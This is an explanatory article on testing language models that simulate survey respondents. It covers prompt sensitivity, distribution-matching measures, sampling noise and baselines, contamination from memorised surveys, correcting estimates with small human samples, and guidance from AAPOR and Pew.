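Fixing a model's settings makes its results repeatable, but they can still depend on details of the prompt, such as the order of the options. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave three open-weight models pairs of policy proposals that adults in Chile, France and Brazil had already chosen between. The models ran at temperature 0, and most prompts gave the respondent's age, sex and position on a left–right scale. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the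 models' choices. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the results cancels out a simple preference for the first or second option.

### What each measure misses

Suppose 20% of people choose each answer on a five-point scale, while a model answers 3 in 80% of cases, 2 and 4 in 10% each, and never 1 or 5. The table shows the model's scores on five common measures.

| Measure | Perfect score | Model's score | What the measure misses |
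|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the mean | 0 | 0 | Spread and shape |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.6 | How far apart the mismatched answers are on the scale |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.36 | How far apart the mismatched answers are on the scale |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 1.0 steps | Whether answers have shifted or bunched together |
| Variance ratio (model ÷ people) | 1 | 0.1 | Average and shape |

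Both means are 3, so a researcher who compared only the means would call the simulation perfect. The five shares differ by 20, 10, 60, 10 and 20 points, and half their sum gives a total variation distance of 0.6. The model's variance is 0.2, a tenth of the human variance of 2. The Wasserstein distance is 1, which means the model's answers would have to move by an average of one step to match the human distribution.

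Total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence ignore the order of the answers, so they suit questions whose answers have no order, such as which party someone supports. If every person chose 1, a model that always answered 2 and a model that always answered 5 would both get the worst possible score on these measures. The Wasserstein distance would be one step for the first model and four for the second. But it would also be one step if every answer were one point too high, which is a different fault from the one in the table.

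A model can match the mean and variance of people's answers and still get the distribution wrong. If half of people choose 2 and half choose 4, the mean is 3 and the variance is 1. A model that answers 3 in 75% of cases, and 1 and 5 in 12.5% each, has the same mean and variance but never gives an answer that a person gave.

Scores for individual predictions can be misleading too. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) compared simulated and real answers for 189 people in a survey about disaster preparedness. One measure it used was the share of predictions within one point of the real answer. In the example with 20% on each option, always answering 3 would score 60% on that measure without using any information about the respondents. The study also used a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, which avoids this problem.

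### Errors that cancel and answers that don't fit together

A model can get the overall figure right and still be far off about individual groups. For example, in a population of two equally large groups, 60% of one and 40% of the other might support a policy. A model that estimates 80% and 20% would get the overall figure of 50% right, but it would be off by 20 points for each group, and its gap between the groups would be three times the true one.

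Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, part of a Pew study, that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults, according to the study's main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

A model can also match the distribution of answers to each question but get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of people answer yes to both of two questions and the other half answer no to both. A model that picks yes or no at random for each question gets both shares right, but half of its simulated people answer yes to one question and no to the other, which no real person did.

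### Sampling noise, baselines and the human ceiling

Human data contain noise, which limits what a test can show. The standard error of a share is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of people. With 100 respondents, it can be as high as 5 points, so the usual 95% margin is about 10 points either way. For a gap between two groups of 100, the standard error can be as high as 7 points.

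Noise also makes distributions look further apart than they are. Two random samples of 100 people from the same population in the five-point example would have an average total variation distance of about 0.11. A simulation of 100 people that scores 0.11 against 100 real people is therefore doing as well as the test can measure. Researchers can estimate this human ceiling by randomly splitting their human sample in half and scoring one half against the other. For predictions about individuals, the equivalent is how often people give the same answer when they take the survey twice.

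Generating more simulated people only makes the model's own average more precise. It does not remove the model's bias or the noise in the human data.

A test also needs simple baselines, because a score that sounds good may be easy to achieve. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a shopping experiment in which 52 young Koreans saw 12 special offers on instant noodles. The table shows how well several models and baselines reproduced the number of packs people said they would buy.

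| Source of predictions | Error in the mean (packs) | Wasserstein distance (packs) |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers to all 12 offers combined | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| The human average for each offer, for everyone | 0 | 2.67 |
| Even spread over all quantities | 4.48 | 4.62 |

None of the ten models matched the human distributions as well as the first baseline, which ignores the offers. That baseline does well here because it uses the participants' own answers, and the offers changed those answers only modestly. The ranking of the models depends on the measure. Qwen's error in the mean was half of Gemini's, but its distributions were further from the human ones.

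The best models beat the baselines at predicting which brand people would choose, but this task was easier because the prompts included each person's stated preferences among the three brands.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia compared language models with predictors built from people's earlier choices. In Chile, always picking the proposal that was more popular overall matched 67.9% of people's later choices, while the language models matched between 53.0% and 61.4%. Building that predictor requires human data, but where such data exist, a language model should at least do better than a popularity ranking before it stands in for individuals.

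### Surveys the model may remember

A model may do well on a published survey because its training text included the results. Rothschild and colleagues warn that the same model may do badly on questions that depend on later events. Accuracy on familiar questions is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, where a simulation would be most useful to researchers.

One safeguard is to test the model on unpublished data, as Moon and colleagues did with an experiment from 2010. However, old data can't show whether a model is up to date. A stronger design is to record the model's predictions before the human survey takes place, as in the preregistered validation in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026). Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan in advance, which also stops researchers from later choosing a measure that makes the model look good.

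### Why a significant result may not generalise

If a researcher runs one prompt 10,000 times, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant. That means the difference would probably appear again in another 10,000 runs of the same prompt, but it might not if the prompt were reworded.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia measured how strongly each proposal divided left-wing from right-wing people in Chile, then did the same for the answers of one model, Qwen3 32B. When the prompt gave a person's political position only as a number from 1 to 10, the correlation between the human and simulated divisions was −0.44. It was +0.41 after they added that 1 meant the extreme left and 10 the extreme right. The first prompt had presumably left it unclear which end of the scale was which. Researchers who used only that prompt could have concluded that the model reverses the views of Chile's left and right.

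Researchers can account for the effect of prompt wording by treating the wordings as a sample too. If ten reasonable wordings give estimates with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of their average is 6/√10, or about 1.9 points. Running each wording more times won't reduce the standard error much.

Automatic judges create the same problem when a study uses a model to classify free text. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models judge a chatbot's replies to invented mental-health patients. They measured agreement between the judges with Cohen's kappa:

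κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Average agreement between the judges was 0.118, well below 0.6, a common minimum for good agreement. Two of the judges agreed 97.6% of the time on whether a reply recommended tests or a specialist, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was zero because nearly every verdict was no. Verdicts from two judges on the same replies also led to opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, about whether patients who gave few details were more or less likely to be advised to seek care than patients who gave many.

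Larger judges may agree more often, but an audit of free-text vignettes should still use several judges and have people check a sample of their decisions.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

When a model fails these tests, a researcher may still be able to use it with a correction based on a small human sample, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference. As in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, the model predicts answers both for a small set of people who have answered and for a large set with only profiles. The estimate is then

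average human answer + λ × (average prediction in the large set − average prediction in the small set)

where λ is the weight given to the predictions. At 0 the model has no influence, and at 1 the formula is the simple correction that van Loon and Kanopka describe.

Suppose the health department asks 200 people about the vaccine and 48% are willing to have it. The model's predictions average 60% for those 200 people and 62% for another 10,000. With λ at 1, the estimate is 48 + (62 − 60), or 50%. The subtraction cancels the model's 12-point overestimate, so the model contributes only its prediction that the larger group is 2 points more willing.

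The gain in precision depends on the predictions. The variance of the estimate, with λ at 1, is approximately

variance of predictions / size of large set + variance of (answer − prediction) / size of small set

If the predictions have half the standard deviation of the real answers and a correlation of 0.5 with them, the standard error falls from 3.5 points to 3.1, as it would from surveying about 265 people instead of 200. But if the predictions vary as much as the answers and the correlation is only 0.3, the standard error rises to 4.2 points, which is worse than ignoring the model. Choosing λ from the data avoids this by giving poor predictions less weight.

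The correction works only if both sets come from the same population, as Wei and Zhu explain for the standard version. If the 200 people are volunteers from a health website, the department will learn only how wrong the model is about those volunteers. The model and prompt must also be the same for both sets. The 200 people's answers must not have been used to fine-tune the model, or its errors will look too small.

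The correction also can't supply information about groups missing from the human sample. If only 20 of the 200 people belong to a group, the standard error for that group can be as high as 11 percentage points before any reduction from using the model. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* warns that asking many models can't replace asking real people.

The result is a better estimate of one quantity, but the simulated people are no more accurate than before. The 10,000 predictions are still 12 points too high on average, and anyone who used them for another purpose would reintroduce the error.

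Researchers can instead adjust the prompt or fine-tune the model until simulated and real people seem interchangeable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this a heuristic approach. It requires researchers to assume that interchangeability on past questions will carry over to a new one, whereas the correction measures the error on the new question itself.

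### Validating each combination

In November 2026, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia proposed that researchers validate each combination of checkpoint, prompt and setting, rather than declare a model good or bad at simulation. They tested nine models at three temperatures on Chilean data, and no combination was best on every measure. Gemma 4 12B agreed most often with real people's choices, at 57.1%. Qwen3 32B's choices made it easiest to tell whether the simulated person was on the left or right, with 92.5% accuracy, but they matched the real person's choices only 52.3% of the time.

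Their proposed standard includes these steps:

- Compare the model with a naive baseline and with predictors built from human data.
- Label both ends of any scale in the prompt.
- Remove important facts from the personas to see what changes.
- Swap the order of the options.
- Measure variety among people, relationships between the policy proposals and political divisions separately.

The study gives good evidence that prompts need testing, since changing one line altered between a fifth and slightly more than a quarter of the choices in each country. Its evidence that simulated people vary less than real people is weaker. On a map that places people according to their choices, the simulated people had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the real variance. But each profile contained at most three facts, and at temperature 0 the model always gives the same answer to the same profile and pair of proposals.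 The design therefore removed much of the variety, as Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge. They also tested only open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters.

A project only has to test the combination of model, prompt and country it will use, then repeat the test if any of these changes. Testing every combination would quickly become too much work, since three models, four prompts and five countries make 60.

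### Professional guidance

The AAPOR task force's report of May 2026 is the most detailed professional guidance on survey research. It recommends judging a model on validity (whether it performs the intended task), performance (how accurately it does so), sensitivity (whether reasonable changes to the prompt or model alter the conclusions) and reliability (whether repeated runs agree). It sets no pass marks, because the acceptable error depends on the use.

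Rothschild and colleagues consider simulated respondents the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when they replace people completely. In that case, they say, a study should ideally still include some human respondents. They would require researchers to disclose what the AI did, how people checked it and how many humans answered. They also say researchers shouldn't call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". When the report came out, AAPOR's members had not yet voted on adding the disclosure rules to its code.

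Some organisations have stricter policies. Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion, according to *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026).

### Tests for each use

The necessary tests depend on what could go wrong if the simulation is inaccurate.

| Use | Tests to run first |
|---|---|
| Finding faults in a questionnaire | Check that the model follows the instructions and question order; compare the faults it finds with those from a human pilot |
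| Choosing which messages to try on people | Compare predicted and real rankings in past experiments, preferably unpublished ones, using several prompts |
| Estimating a mean or share | Compare with a recent human sample and simple baselines, then correct the estimate |
| Comparing groups | Measure the error in each group as well as the gap, with enough real people in each |
| Planning a study's size or counting severe cases | Check the variance ratio and the shares at both ends of the scale |
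| Generating patients for teaching | Check the case mix for each disease and the variety within each group; have clinicians review a sample |
| Generating health records for research | Run all the checks on groups, spread and case mix; compare combinations of answers; repeat a known analysis on real and simulated records |

Using a model to test a questionnaire requires the least evidence if real people will still answer the final version, because a false alarm only wastes some of the researcher's time. Using one to generate health records for research requires the most, because other researchers may use the records to study relationships that nobody thought to check.

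Some groups, such as people with most rare diseases, may have no suitable human benchmark. Researchers can still use a simulation to draft questions for members of those groups, but without a benchmark they cannot tell whether the simulation's answers are accurate.
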